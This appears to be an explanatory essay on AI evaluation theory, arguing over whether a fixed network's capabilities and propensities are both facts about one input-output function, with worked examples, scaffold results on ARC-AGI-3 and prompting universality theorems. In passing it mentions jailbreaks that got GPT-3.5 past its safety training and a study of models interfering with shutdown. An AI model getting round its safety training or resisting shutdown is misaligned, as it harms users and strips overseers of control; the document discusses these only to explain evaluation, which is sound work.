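# Whether a fixed trained network has capabilities distinct from its input-output behaviour

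## What a fixed network is, and the argument that it has only behaviour

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible fragment of text is to come next. Developers train the network with an algorithm that adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until it predicts text well. Further training usually adjusts the weights again so that the network answers questions and follows instructions. After training, the weights stay fixed, and what the network does for its users depends on those weights and on what the users put in.

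People who test these networks distinguish between a model's capabilities and its propensities. A *capability* is something the model can do, such as write working code or give usable instructions for making a poison. A *propensity* is something it tends to do, such as decline to give those instructions. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of methods for testing AI safety, calls this the most fundamental distinction in the evaluation of AI. The distinction also appears in regulation. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's code of practice for AI models requires developers to look for sources of risk beyond capabilities, including propensities such as a tendency to hallucinate (to present invented statements as fact).

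Mathematically, though, a network with fixed weights is one function. This raises the question of whether capability and propensity are two things in the network or two descriptions of that function.

### How a fixed network produces text

Before text reaches the network, a separate program called the tokeniser cuts it into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The network receives a list of tokens, up to a maximum length called the context window, and returns one score for every token in the vocabulary. If $V$ is the vocabulary and $\theta$ stands for the weights, the network is a function $p_\theta$ that maps a list of tokens $x$ to a vector $z$ of $|V|$ scores.

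A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(i \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $T$, the temperature, is a number the operator picks. Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, with scores 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1 their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. At temperature 0.5 they are about 87, 12 and a little under 2 per cent. The top token becomes more likely even though the weights and the input stay the same.

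Next, a sampling procedure picks one token. Greedy sampling always takes the most probable; other procedures draw at random according to the probabilities, often after throwing out the unlikely candidates. The software adds the chosen token to the end of the list and calls the network again on the longer list, and so on until a stop marker comes up. An answer of five hundred tokens takes five hundred calls. The probability of a whole answer $y_1, \ldots, y_n$ is the product of the probabilities at each call:

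$$P(y_1, \ldots, y_n \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} P(y_k \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{k-1})$$

Once someone has chosen a temperature and a sampling procedure, a function that only scores possible next tokens determines the probability of every possible reply to every possible input.

In a fixed network, only the weights are fixed. During a conversation, the list of tokens contains everything the user and the model have written so far, so the network receives a new, longer input at every turn. If a user invents a rule in the first message, the model can apply it in the tenth without any change to its weights, but the rule is gone in a new conversation. The same holds for an agent, which is a model inside software that lets it use tools over many steps. The software adds the result of each step to the list, and if the agent saves a note to a file and reads it the next day, the note comes back as input.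 Fine-tuning, by contrast, is further training, which changes the weights and so produces a different function.

### Where the model ends

Users interact with the function $p_\theta$ through a fair amount of other software. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, list the tokeniser, the softmax with its temperature, the sampling procedure and the random seed. Commercial products add input and output filters, a system prompt (text that the developer inserts ahead of the user's first message), documentation for tools, and outside programs that may run the code a model writes. Engineers often call the part of this software that manages the model's context, tools and repeated calls the *scaffold*. Any of these items could count as part of the model or as a condition under which somebody uses it, so one has to decide which items to include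 in "the model" before asking what it can do.

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin define the model narrowly, as the core function, and treat everything else as background conditions of a test. They compare it to testing whether a man, Kevin, can tell Ming vases from forgeries. The lighting and the time he has to look at each vase matter, but they aren't part of Kevin. Their main reason for the narrow definition is that evaluators vary the surrounding software between tests while still talking about the same model. Some evaluators skip text and read the token probabilities directly, which makes sense only if the model is the thing that produces the probabilities. Harding and Sharadin also exclude hardware, since people who claim that GPT-4 can pass a bar exam do not mean GPT-4 on a particular set of chips.

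Harding and Sharadin do not count the tokeniser as part of the network, although it would seem natural to, since a network is trained and ordinarily used with only one. They leave it out because changing it can reveal something about the same weights. In an experiment they cite, Mirchandani and colleagues altered the tokenisation on a set of abstract reasoning puzzles and got significantly better performance.

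They admit that the choice is largely one of convention, and they propose a "fixed point" perspective for making it. To the extent that a feature stays the same across all evaluations of a model, it makes sense to treat it as part of the model. When a scaffold chains many model calls together in complicated ways, they think it is appropriate to call the result a new model. If outside testers can reach a chatbot only through one system prompt and one filter, then the prompt and filter are fixed points in their evaluations, and "the model" they test includes more than the one the developer's own staff test. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) uses the same division for reporting test results. It lists architecture, parameters and version under "identity conditions", and temperature, tools and limits on tokens or queries under "operational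 context".

Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues draw a wider boundary in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*. They consider the *AI system*, which is the model together with its system prompts, scaffolding and any databases from which it retrieves text. They write for auditors, and their example shows why an auditor would want this boundary. A model may be unable to carry out cyberattacks by itself, but the system may be able to if the system prompt contains documentation for attack software. On the narrower boundary, the documentation is part of the input, and it was already true of the weights that this documentation plus a request would produce a working attack.

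The narrow boundary, which includes only the network, fits better here because the question is whether a trained network has capabilities distinct from its input-output behaviour. But a system that also included a fixed tokeniser, sampling procedure and system prompt would still be a function from inputs to probability distributions over outputs. It would stop being one only if it included a component whose contents change between uses, such as a database that accumulates notes.

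One condition of use is the *prompting strategy*, a rule that turns each *query* into an input that a language model can process. In a test of addition, a query might be the pair (23, 34), and the input might be the question "What is 23 + 34?". The rule might also put some solved sums before the question or add a request to reason step by step. Harding and Sharadin count any function from queries to inputs as a prompting strategy. This broad definition matters because performance on the same queries can differ a lot from one strategy to another.

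### "Can" and "wants"

The usual definitions come from people who test AI systems. Apollo Research's *A Starter Guide For Evals* (2024) separates tests of whether a model "can" do something from tests of whether it "wants" to, meaning whether it tends to show the behaviour. In the guide's example, a very powerful model might be capable of creating new pandemic viruses but aligned enough that it never does so in practice.

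Sharkey and colleagues, who also work at Apollo Research, define a system's propensity as its "tendency ... to express one behavior over another". Their example is GPT-3.5, the model behind an early version of ChatGPT, which had a propensity to politely refuse requests for harmful or discriminatory content. It was still capable of producing such content, as users showed when they "jailbroke" it by finding inputs that got around its safety training.

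The same paper divides capabilities more finely, according to the resources and opportunities a system has, which it calls *affordances*. A system's absolute capabilities are everything it could do given any affordances, and its contextual capabilities are what it could do right now with the ones it has. Its reachable capabilities also include what it could do with affordances it could get for itself from its current position. The paper suggests that GPT-4 may be unable to add two six-digit numbers unaided, but that with web access it could find a calculator, so the sum is within its reachable capabilities.

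Other working definitions look similar but have different implications. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a coding model, defines capabilities as the tasks a model can complete and propensities as the behaviours it may exhibit while completing them. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) defines a capability as what a system can do under a stated evaluation protocol, and avoids inferring "intent" or "drives" from outputs. This is a much weaker notion than absolute capability in the sense of Sharkey and colleagues. Read strictly, it implies that changing the protocol changes the capability under discussion.

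Testers use two methods to study capability and propensity. In red-teaming, they try many inputs to look for a behaviour, and success shows that the behaviour exists. In benchmarking, they estimate how likely a behaviour is on a given set of inputs. Apollo Research uses each method for both capability and propensity. A single score can also reflect both. Grey and Segerie give the example of truthfulness, which requires knowledge of the facts (a capability) and a habit of reporting them honestly (a propensity). A model may therefore score higher on truthfulness than its predecessor only because it knows more.

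The evidence for GPT-3.5's propensity was its outputs on ordinary requests, and the evidence for its capability was its outputs on jailbreaks. Both kinds of evidence consisted of input-output behaviour, observed on different inputs.

### Three senses of "behaviour"

Whether capability is "only behaviour" depends on what the word covers, and people who write about AI use it in at least three ways.

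*Observed behaviour* is the set of outputs that a model has actually produced. Sharkey and colleagues define "behaviors" similarly, as what a system actually produces and the context in which it does so. *Typical behaviour* is what a model does on average over the inputs it is likely to receive in use, which a good benchmark is meant to estimate. The *input-output function* maps every possible input, including those nobody will ever give, to a distribution over outputs.

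This last object is finite, because the vocabulary and the context window are, but it is far too big to write down. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{4699}$ inputs that are exactly a thousand tokens long. Apollo Research warns that behavioural tests cover only "a small slice of the potential input space", which understates how little they cover.

A model that is saved to disk after training and never run has no observed behaviour, and if nobody ever plans to run it, it is hard to see what its typical behaviour would be. Its input-output function is still complete, so capability goes beyond observed behaviour. This is the point psychologists and linguists make when they distinguish *competence*, an underlying capacity, from *performance*, the way the capacity shows on one occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies this distinction to a test of whether a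 model can keep track of another person's false belief. A model without instruction training may fail the test because it cannot answer in the required format, but the probabilities it assigns to the alternative answers may still show the competence. Those probabilities are values of the input-output function even though they never appeared as text.

Test results can also leave open which of two tendencies a model has. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, imagine a model that interferes with attempts to shut it down much less often than other models do. It may have a weaker tendency towards self-preservation, or a weaker tendency to interfere with any process that humans have set up, including shutdown. Both explanations fit the results, but they give different predictions for a threat to the model that does not look like a shutdown, so they differ about the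 input-output function beyond the observed behaviour.

### The argument in steps

Testing a person changes them, so there is no practical way to separate what they would do from the effects of the last attempt. People remember the question, get tired, or change their minds, and nobody can return a brain to yesterday's state and try another wording. Anyone who has a network's weights can run it again from the same state, with as many wordings as they like. This makes it natural to think of the network as a table of inputs and outputs, and to reason as follows.

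1. With fixed weights, a model is a function from inputs to probability distributions over outputs.
2. Whatever the model does in any circumstance is a value of that function, or a draw from one.
3. A capability is a fact about what the model does in some circumstances.
4. A propensity, as a tendency to produce one behaviour over another, is also a fact about what the model does in some circumstances. So capability and propensity are both facts about the input-output function.
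5. So they do not differ in kind.

The conclusion concerns the whole function, so someone who accepts it can still hold that a model has capabilities that no test has brought out and no ordinary user will ever see. They do have to give up the idea that a capability is something in addition to the function, which the model possesses and then uses or holds back.

Each step has met or invites an objection. Step 1, that a model is a single function, depends on where one draws the model's boundary. A product with a memory that fills up between uses is one unchanging function only if the memory counts as input. Step 2, that everything a model does is a value of the function, looks doubtful to anyone who counts the internal computation as something the model does, because two networks can compute the same outputs differently. Harding and Sharadin dispute step 3, that a capability is just a fact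 about what happens in some circumstances, because a right answer can come about by coincidence. They propose that a model can do a thing when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Järviniemi and colleagues give a reason to resist step 4, the move to facts about the function. They treat propensities as hidden properties that researchers infer to explain and predict a model's outputs, and what explains a pattern may not be a fact about the pattern. The conclusion, step 5, may not follow even if the other steps are right, because two facts about one function can be of different kinds. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, for example, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) define a capability as a property that is always better to have more of, and a propensity as one that a model can have too much or too little of.

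## Capability and propensity as two summaries of one function

If the argument is right that a fixed network has only its input-output function, evaluators who report both a capability and a propensity are reporting two facts about that function. A simple proposal defines both using the model's success rates under different conditions of use. The model's propensity to succeed is the average of those rates over typical use, and its capability is the highest rate under any condition the evaluator allows.

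### The average and the maximum

Take a task on which an evaluator can tell success from failure, such as adding two-digit numbers. The evaluator fixes a set of queries $Q$, here pairs of numbers, and a condition of use $c$, which consists of a prompting strategy, a sampling setting and whatever scaffold surrounds the model. For each query $q$, the input-output function then determines the probability that the model's reply will be correct. The success rate under $c$ is the mean of these probabilities:

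$$s(c) = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} P(\text{correct reply} \mid q, c)$$

Each condition has its own success rate. Let $w(c)$ be the share of requests in typical use that people make under condition $c$, and let $E$ be the elicitation set, which contains the conditions that a capability claim allows. Then

$$\text{propensity to succeed} = \sum_{c} w(c)\, s(c), \qquad \text{capability} = \max_{c \in E} s(c)$$

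If $E$ includes every condition that people typically use, the capability cannot be lower than the propensity, because an average cannot exceed the largest value being averaged. If $E$ leaves some of those conditions out, the model's success rate in ordinary use may exceed its measured capability, which can look absurd. This can happen when a test uses a plainer set-up than the product does.

Adding a pass mark to the maximum gives a yes-or-no answer. Harding and Sharadin call this the orthodox analysis, on which a model is able to do a task if and only if there are some background conditions under which it does the task reliably across queries. They suggest that people in machine learning mostly work with this conception, but they reject it because a model can be reliably right by coincidence. The pass mark depends on the task. For example, they note that people may worry if a model writes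 hate speech in any situation at all.

Capability can depend on whether one averages over queries before or after choosing the best prompt. Suppose a model solves half of the queries when the prompt asks for an immediate answer, and the other half when the prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning. Each strategy has a success rate of 50 per cent, so the capability is 50 per cent if $E$ contains only those two. But any function from queries to inputs counts as a prompting strategy, so a third strategy could use whichever prompt works for each query and succeed 100 per cent of the time. Whether $E$ should include that strategy depends on whether anyone could know in advance which prompt a query needs. An unrestricted $E$ would even include strategies whose prompts supply the answer.

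The formulas apply to any behaviour, not just successes. An evaluator can replace "correct reply" with "refuses the request" or "flatters the user" and get the rate of that behaviour under each condition. GPT-3.5's propensity to refuse harmful requests was an average of such rates, and the jailbreaks showed that its maximum rate of harmful replies was well above its average rate.

A capability test can look like a special case of a propensity test, in which the evaluator sorts replies into successes and failures and measures how often the model succeeds. This describes an ordinary benchmark well. A benchmark usually averages over a fixed set of prompts, so on the definitions above its score is a propensity to succeed on those prompts, even if people call it a capability. The description fits a search for the best prompt less well. Each success rate in the search is a propensity under one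 condition, but the highest rate gives little information about how the model behaves under the others.

So the choice of behaviour is separate from the choice of summary. A red-teamer who searches for any prompt that makes a model lie is looking for a maximum, even though lying is a standard example of a propensity. In practice, evaluators mostly take maxima of success, probably because more success is always better, which gives them an obvious direction to search in. Other propensities, such as caution, have no such direction because a model can have too much or too little of them, and some researchers measure these on a different kind of scale.

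### Agreement on a set of inputs

Another definition drops the conditions of use and mentions only inputs. On this *domain conceptualisation*, a model $f$ has a capability when its outputs match those of a target function $g$ on a set of inputs $A$. For addition, $g$ returns the correct sum, and $A$ might contain all 8,100 questions of the form "What is x + y?" where $x$ and $y$ are two-digit numbers. A language model returns a probability distribution, and many tasks have more than one right answer, so a workable version needs a set of acceptable answers for each input. The degree of match is then the probability that the model gives one of them, averaged over $A$.

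A prompting strategy $c$ turns the queries into a set of inputs, and the success rate $s(c)$ measures how well $f$ matches $g$ on those inputs. Taking the maximum over $E$ picks the set of inputs with the best match. Typical success also measures how well $f$ matches $g$, but over the inputs that users send, with more weight on the common ones. On the domain conceptualisation, then, "can add when asked plainly" and "tends to add correctly when asked plainly" describe the same agreement between $f$ and $g$.

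Whether a model counts as having a capability now depends on the choice of $A$. A program that prints 100 for every input gives the right sum for 81 of the 8,100 pairs (10 + 90, 11 + 89 and so on). If $A$ contains only those pairs, the program matches addition perfectly, but nobody would conclude that it can add two-digit numbers. The evaluator therefore has to fix $A$ from the task, before looking at where the model succeeds. Harding and Sharadin ask for success across a range of appropriate queries for a similar reason, and they observe that hand-picked examples are weaker evidence of what a model can do.

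### Two invented models

An invented example shows how far apart the average and the maximum can be. Model A is very sensitive to how people ask, and model B is not sensitive at all. Each figure is a model's success rate on the same tasks, with one try per task.

| Kind of request | Share of typical use | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 90% | 20% | 55% |
| Request with worked examples | 9% | 60% | 55% |
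| Expert prompt | 1% | 95% | 55% |

Model A's typical success is 0.90 × 20 + 0.09 × 60 + 0.01 × 95, or about 24 per cent. Model B's is 55 per cent. If the elicitation set contains all three kinds of request, A's capability is 95 per cent and B's is still 55 per cent. A is therefore more capable than B, despite having a lower propensity to succeed.

The capability ranking depends on the elicitation set. Without expert prompts, A's capability drops to 60 per cent, just above B's. With only plain requests, it drops to 20 per cent, and B ranks as much more capable. This last set also produces the oddity mentioned above, because A succeeds on 24 per cent of typical requests despite a "capability" of 20 per cent.

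Which number matters depends on what the model is being assessed for. A company that wants a model for customers who type whatever comes to mind should choose B. Someone worried about what a skilled and patient person could do with the model should look at A's 95 per cent. Expert prompts make up only one request in a hundred overall, but a malicious user can make every request an expert prompt.

The ranking by typical success can also change while the weights stay the same. If A's users learned to include worked examples, its typical success would rise, and it would match B's once about seven in eight requests had them and the rest were plain.

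### How many tries

At a temperature above zero, the same input can lead to a different reply each time, and someone who needs only one good reply can keep asking. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, the probability of at least one success in $k$ tries is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

Evaluators call this quantity pass@k. The formula assumes that the tries are independent, which is exactly true when a fixed network starts from the same input each time with fresh random numbers. Under greedy decoding, every try gives the same reply, so pass@k is the same for every k.

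Suppose a model solves a problem once in 100 tries, and we estimate its chance of success on each try, $p$, as 1 per cent. The probability of at least one success in 256 tries is then $1 - 0.99^{256}$, or about 92 per cent. The same model's success rate on the same problem can thus be 1 per cent or 92 per cent depending on the number of tries, so a capability claim has to include that number. The 92 per cent is also uncertain, because one success in 100 tries is little evidence about $p$. A 95 per cent confidence interval for $p$ runs from about 0.025 to 5.4 per cent. The chance of at least one success in 256 tries is about 6 per cent at the bottom of that range and nearly 100 per cent at the top.

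Repeated tries help only on tasks where the outcome varies from one try to the next. Model B's 55 per cent could mean that it always solves 55 per cent of the tasks and never solves the others, in which case ten tries would leave it at 55 per cent. It could also mean that B has a 55 per cent chance on every task, in which case ten tries would take it above 99.9 per cent, ahead of A's single try with an expert prompt. A success rate averaged over tasks does not distinguish these cases, so an evaluator allowing repeated tries has to measure the rate on each task separately.

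Someone also has to find the good reply among the bad ones. Automatic tests may do this for a computer program. But if the task is to write a plan that takes months to carry out, and each try has a 1 per cent chance of working, 256 tries will produce two or three working plans on average. The user will have no easy way to tell which they are. In such a case pass@k overstates what the user can get from the model.

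Without a limit on $k$, almost everything becomes a capability. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token at random from the vocabulary. It has some chance of producing any text, so with unlimited tries it would "solve" any problem whose solution someone can write down. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it would need around $10^{47}$ tries to produce a particular ten-token answer. Harding and Sharadin think very few ability claims are true of UNIFORM, and any realistic limit on tries leads to the same conclusion.

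### One model on two scaffolds

In a real case from September 2026, the scaffold had an equally large effect. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal and plan. ARC Prize, which runs it, scores a model by how many actions it needs compared with a human baseline. Although this score isn't a plain success rate, one can average and maximise it in the same way.

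According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one scaffold and 99.9 per cent with another. These headline figures also differ in reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts. The 62.7 per cent came at the "max" setting and the 99.9 per cent at "high". ARC Prize's full results allow a comparison at equal effort:

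| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Provider Adapter scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At equal effort, the gap is about 36 points at "max" and 45 at "high". *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, makes a starker comparison. With the adapter and no reasoning effort, Astra scored 34 points higher than its own best result on the standard scaffold.

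The scaffolds differ in what the model gets back from earlier in the game. The standard scaffold, which is the same for every company's models, returns only the notes the model kept. The adapter uses context-management features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, and when the record grows too long, it replaces old material with a summary, which is called compaction. Astra's 99.9 per cent run with the adapter cost about $19,000, and its 62.7 per cent run with the standard scaffold cost about $26,000.

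Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had made the case for retained reasoning and compaction using an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model scored 13.3 per cent on the public games with the official scaffold and 38.3 per cent with the two features enabled. The official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each turn. The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra also suggest that these features raise them.

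OpenAI adds that its products, ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, already use both features. If so, most people use these models with features that the standard scaffold lacks, and a score on it could understate even typical performance. ARC Prize uses the standard scaffold because it wants to compare models from different companies under one minimal interface, and because it believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games that way. In September it decided to publish labelled results for both scaffolds, since they measure different things.

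The ranking problem from the invented example also appears in newer results for real models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a short press report on results ARC Prize released in December, gives GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3 per cent on the standard scaffold and 100 with an adapter. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8 on the standard scaffold and 97.5 with an adapter. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard scaffold with 81.2 per cent, but the report gives no adapter score for it. If the elicitation set contains only the standard scaffold, Claude ranks first and Gemini last. If it also contains an adapter, Astra's capability is 100 per cent and Gemini's is 97.5, but we can infer only that Claude's is at least 81.2.

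An elicitation set can also include too much. Before Astra, a team at Duke University helped test Anthropic's Opus 4.6 with a scaffold hand-built for a particular game. The Decoder reports that the model scored 97.1 per cent on the game that the scaffold's builders knew and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar one. Much of the 97.1 per cent is presumably due to the builders' work. ARC Prize similarly treats Astra's results with PRO-LONG, a scaffold that let it write and run code, as the combined performance of the model and its tools. An adapter that only preserves the model's earlier reasoning is easier to accept as a means of elicitation, because it contains no strategy for any game.

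### Showing that a model can, and that it cannot

An evaluator can show that a capability reaches some pass mark by finding one condition in $E$ under which the success rate reaches it, but showing that the capability falls short requires establishing that the rate does so under every condition in $E$. Apart from measurement error, testing another condition can raise the highest rate found so far but never lower it, so a search that stops before covering all of $E$ gives a lower bound on the capability.

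A single success shows only that the success rate under one condition is above zero, which is sometimes enough to establish a capability. If a model produces a correct proof of a hard theorem, luck is not a serious explanation, so we can conclude from one trial that it can prove that theorem. To conclude that it can add two-digit numbers, however, we need a run of successes on many pairs under the same condition.

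Failure is weaker evidence that a model cannot do something than success is that it can. In Harding and Sharadin's example, Kevin, a vase expert, may miss a forgery when he is distracted or the light is bad, but he still has the ability to spot forgeries. They point out that language models have produced better results with the same weights when the prompt included worked examples or asked for step-by-step reasoning, or when the sampling procedure was changed. GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores on ARC-AGI-3 looked like evidence of a limit in the model, but they rose after OpenAI changed two settings.

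Even under one condition, a model can fail an evaluator's test 100 times at something a persistent user would almost certainly get from it. After 100 failures in 100 tries, a success rate of nearly 3 per cent is still within the usual 95 per cent confidence limit. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in 256 tries is above 99.9 per cent.

Testing every possible input could prove that a model cannot do something, but there are too many inputs to test. An evaluator can make the search manageable by shrinking $E$. If $E$ contains only three prompt templates and one temperature, "cannot" becomes an ordinary statistical claim that a large enough sample can support. But that claim covers only those three templates, so it doesn't rule out an attacker succeeding with a different one.

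Searching over prompting strategies can also lead an evaluator to overestimate the success rate. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 strategies on 100 queries each, and the true success rate is 50 per cent for all of them. Chance alone will make the highest-scoring strategy score about 59 per cent on average. The evaluator can avoid this error by picking the strategy on one set of queries and measuring its success rate on a fresh set.

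Averages do not have this asymmetry. With a random sample of 400 typical requests, an evaluator can estimate model A's typical success rate to within about 4 points either way, and the result can be evidence against a high propensity as easily as for one. But the sample would contain only about four expert prompts, so it would be nearly useless for finding A's 95 per cent success rate on them. It would also almost always miss rare behaviour, such as something terrible that a model does once in a million typical requests.

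### Whether the two differ in kind

The last step of the argument went from "capability and propensity are both facts about the input-output function" to "they do not differ in kind". A town's average temperature and its record high are likewise both facts about one series of readings, and the record high is not a further property of the town that helps produce the weather. For anyone who accepts the definitions, the step is sound if "do not differ in kind" means that there is no such further property, but it fails if the phrase means that there is no important difference. A third invented model that succeeds at about 24 per cent of tasks however people ask would have the same propensity to succeed as model A but a quarter of its capability, so neither number can replace the other.

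The premise of that step also needs correcting, because the function fixes every success rate $s(c)$ but not the weights $w$, which describe how people use the model, or the set $E$, which an evaluator chooses. A's propensity to succeed would rise if its users learned to write better prompts, and its capability would fall if a regulator decided that expert prompts did not count. Strictly, each is a fact about the function together with a choice of conditions. This does not make capability something extra in the network, because the users' habits and the evaluator's choice are both outside it.

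On this view, an evaluator who says that A is more capable than B has not made a definite claim unless they also state the conditions and the number of tries. A definite claim would be that A solves 95 per cent of these tasks in one try with an expert prompt, and about 24 per cent with the prompts people usually write.

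## Why "some input produces it" is too weak

Step 3 of the argument took a capability to be a fact about what the model does in some circumstances. On the loosest reading, the elicitation set contains every possible input, and a model can do whatever at least one of them gets it to do. This reading gives almost every capability to almost anything, including untrained networks. It still has some appeal, because nobody has to choose a set of conditions and capability becomes a fact about the function alone.

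### Lucky answers and dictated answers

If "some input produces it" only means that the output is possible, then even UNIFORM, the model that ignores its input and picks every token at random, can answer any question that has a written answer.

The obvious correction is to require that some input make the behaviour likely, for example with a probability of at least one half. UNIFORM then has no capabilities, because it is very unlikely to give even a particular one-token answer.

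This correction does not handle a case from Harding and Sharadin. A user tells a model "Whatever I ask, output 57" and then asks for 23 + 34. The model answers 57, which is correct, and it would do so nearly every time. In a variant, the user asks for a random number between 50 and 60, and the model happens to pick 57. Harding and Sharadin hold that neither answer is evidence that the model can add, because the model was doing something else that happened to give the sum. They propose testing whether the model was "trying" to add. But even without that test, we can see that the first answer isn't evidence of addition, because the person who wrote the prompt had already done the sum.

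A model that can copy text from its input can "prove" a theorem if the prompt contains the proof, or "find" the best move in a chess position if the prompt names it. Ordinary chatbots can copy text, so if having a capability only requires that some input produces the right output, they have nearly every capability whose results someone can write down.

### A transformer that runs any program

Copying covers only questions the prompt's writer can already answer. Several theorems about transformers, the design behind most large language models, go further. A transformer compares each position in a text with others and draws information mainly from those that match best, a process called attention.

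*Ask, and It Shall Be Given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a single transformer of fixed size can compute every computable function, given the right prompt. A function is computable if some program can work it out in a finite number of steps, so the theorem covers addition, factoring large numbers and perfect play in chess. The prompt depends on the function but not on the input, so one prompt for addition works for every pair of numbers, however long.

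Their idea is to put a program in the prompt and have the transformer run it. They first define a very simple computer with two endless tapes of 0s and 1s and a head that points to one cell on each tape. A program for it is a list of instructions, and each instruction does one of the following:

- move a head one cell to the left or right
- write a 0 or a 1 in the cell under a head
- jump to another instruction if that cell contains a particular digit
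- halt

Qiu and colleagues prove that such programs can compute anything a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) can, and nearly as fast. The prompt encodes the instructions, and the question follows it. The transformer carries out the instructions one at a time and adds a record of each step to its output. It has nowhere else to store the Turing machine's tapes, so it reconstructs their contents from this record whenever it needs them. A simple routine then extracts the answer from the output.

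The theorem would be uninteresting if something other than the transformer and the program computed the functions, and Qiu and colleagues rule this out. The transformer is finite, so it cannot have memorised infinitely many functions. The prompt is also finite, so it cannot list every answer when there are infinitely many possible questions. The routines that encode the question and extract the answer run for too short a time to compute the functions themselves, since many functions take far longer to compute than it takes to read the question and write the answer.

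The proof relies on idealisations. It assumes exact arithmetic, greedy decoding and text that can grow without limit, whereas a real context window runs out. It also replaces softmax attention, which spreads over many positions, with "hardmax" attention, which goes entirely to the best match. Petrov (2025) warns in *Universal In-context Approximation*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, that this replacement matters. Softmax attention spreads out more as a text gets longer, so a real transformer cannot keep picking out a single position in a very long record. Qiu and colleagues also set the weights by hand rather than by training.

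Their transformer would play perfect chess with the right prompt and enough time, yet nothing in its weights relates to chess. It is like a new laptop with no software on it. We might say the laptop "can" do someone's tax return, but we would mean only that it can run programs and that somebody could write one for tax returns.

### Prompts made of numbers

The other theorems use a different kind of prompt. A transformer first replaces each token with a list of numbers, called an embedding. With a *soft prompt*, the operator supplies the embeddings directly, so they need not correspond to any token. *Prefix-tuning* inserts such lists at every layer of the network.

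In *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) prove that a single attention head with the right prefix can approximate any continuous function on a hypersphere (the surface of a ball in many dimensions) as closely as one likes. For functions that turn one sequence into another, they use a transformer whose depth grows in proportion to the length of the sequence.

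The construction, which Petrov's thesis sets out in full, is a form of interpolation. Someone picks points $p_1, \ldots, p_N$ all over the sphere and works out the target function $f$ at each of them. The prefix stores every point together with its value. When a question $x$ comes in, the head returns

$$\hat f(x) = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{\lambda \langle x,\, p_k \rangle} f(p_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{\lambda \langle x,\, p_k \rangle}}$$

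Here $\langle x, p_k \rangle$ is larger the closer $x$ is to $p_k$, and $\lambda$ controls how fast a point's influence falls off with distance. The result is an average of the stored values in which the nearest points count most. It gets arbitrarily close to $f(x)$ with enough points and a large enough $\lambda$. The weights do not depend on $f$ or on the precision, so everything specific to $f$ is in the prefix, which is in effect a table of $f$'s values.

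That table may have to be enormous. Petrov's bound on its length grows as $\epsilon^{-(10 + 14m + 4m^2)}$, where $\epsilon$ is the largest error allowed and $m$ is the dimension of the sphere. The theorem requires $m$ to be at least 8. At $m = 8$ the bound grows as $\epsilon^{-378}$, so halving the error multiplies it by $2^{378}$, or roughly $10^{114}$. Petrov points out that the bound may not be tight, and much shorter prefixes could be enough.

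*Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) shows that the weights don't have to be built by hand. Its network has a single attention layer and random weights that are never trained. If the network is wide enough, then with probability 1, for any given function from a broad class of continuous functions, there is a soft prompt that makes the network approximate it. As in Petrov's construction, the prompt is made from known values of the function, and attention averages them. Statisticians call this kind of averaging kernel regression.

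Hsu and Lai add a way to fit the prompt to whatever weights the network has, so, in their words, "pretraining is optional". They start from the attention scores that would produce the right average. Then, for each known value, they solve a system of linear equations to find a list of numbers that the random weights will turn into the right score. They also raise the prompt's scores to suppress the question's attention to itself, which doesn't belong in the average.

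On the loose reading, a capability is whatever some soft prompt can produce. An untrained network would then already be able to approximate every function in this class, and training would add none of them to what it can do.

### What the theorems leave open about real models

The input-output function defined here takes lists of tokens. A soft prompt is inserted after the tokens have been converted to vectors, so strictly speaking it is not an input to that function. The theorems about soft prompts therefore concern a function that the same weights compute over a larger set of inputs.

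A counting argument in Petrov's thesis shows that the difference in capacity is real. With greedy decoding, each prompt leads to one output, so the $V^N$ prompts of $N$ tokens from a vocabulary of $V$ can lead to at most $V^N$ different outputs. Meta's LLaMA-7B has a vocabulary of 32,000, so its one-token prompts have at most 32,000 different continuations. Petrov found 46,812 different ten-token continuations by varying a single soft token instead, and he did not look for all of them.

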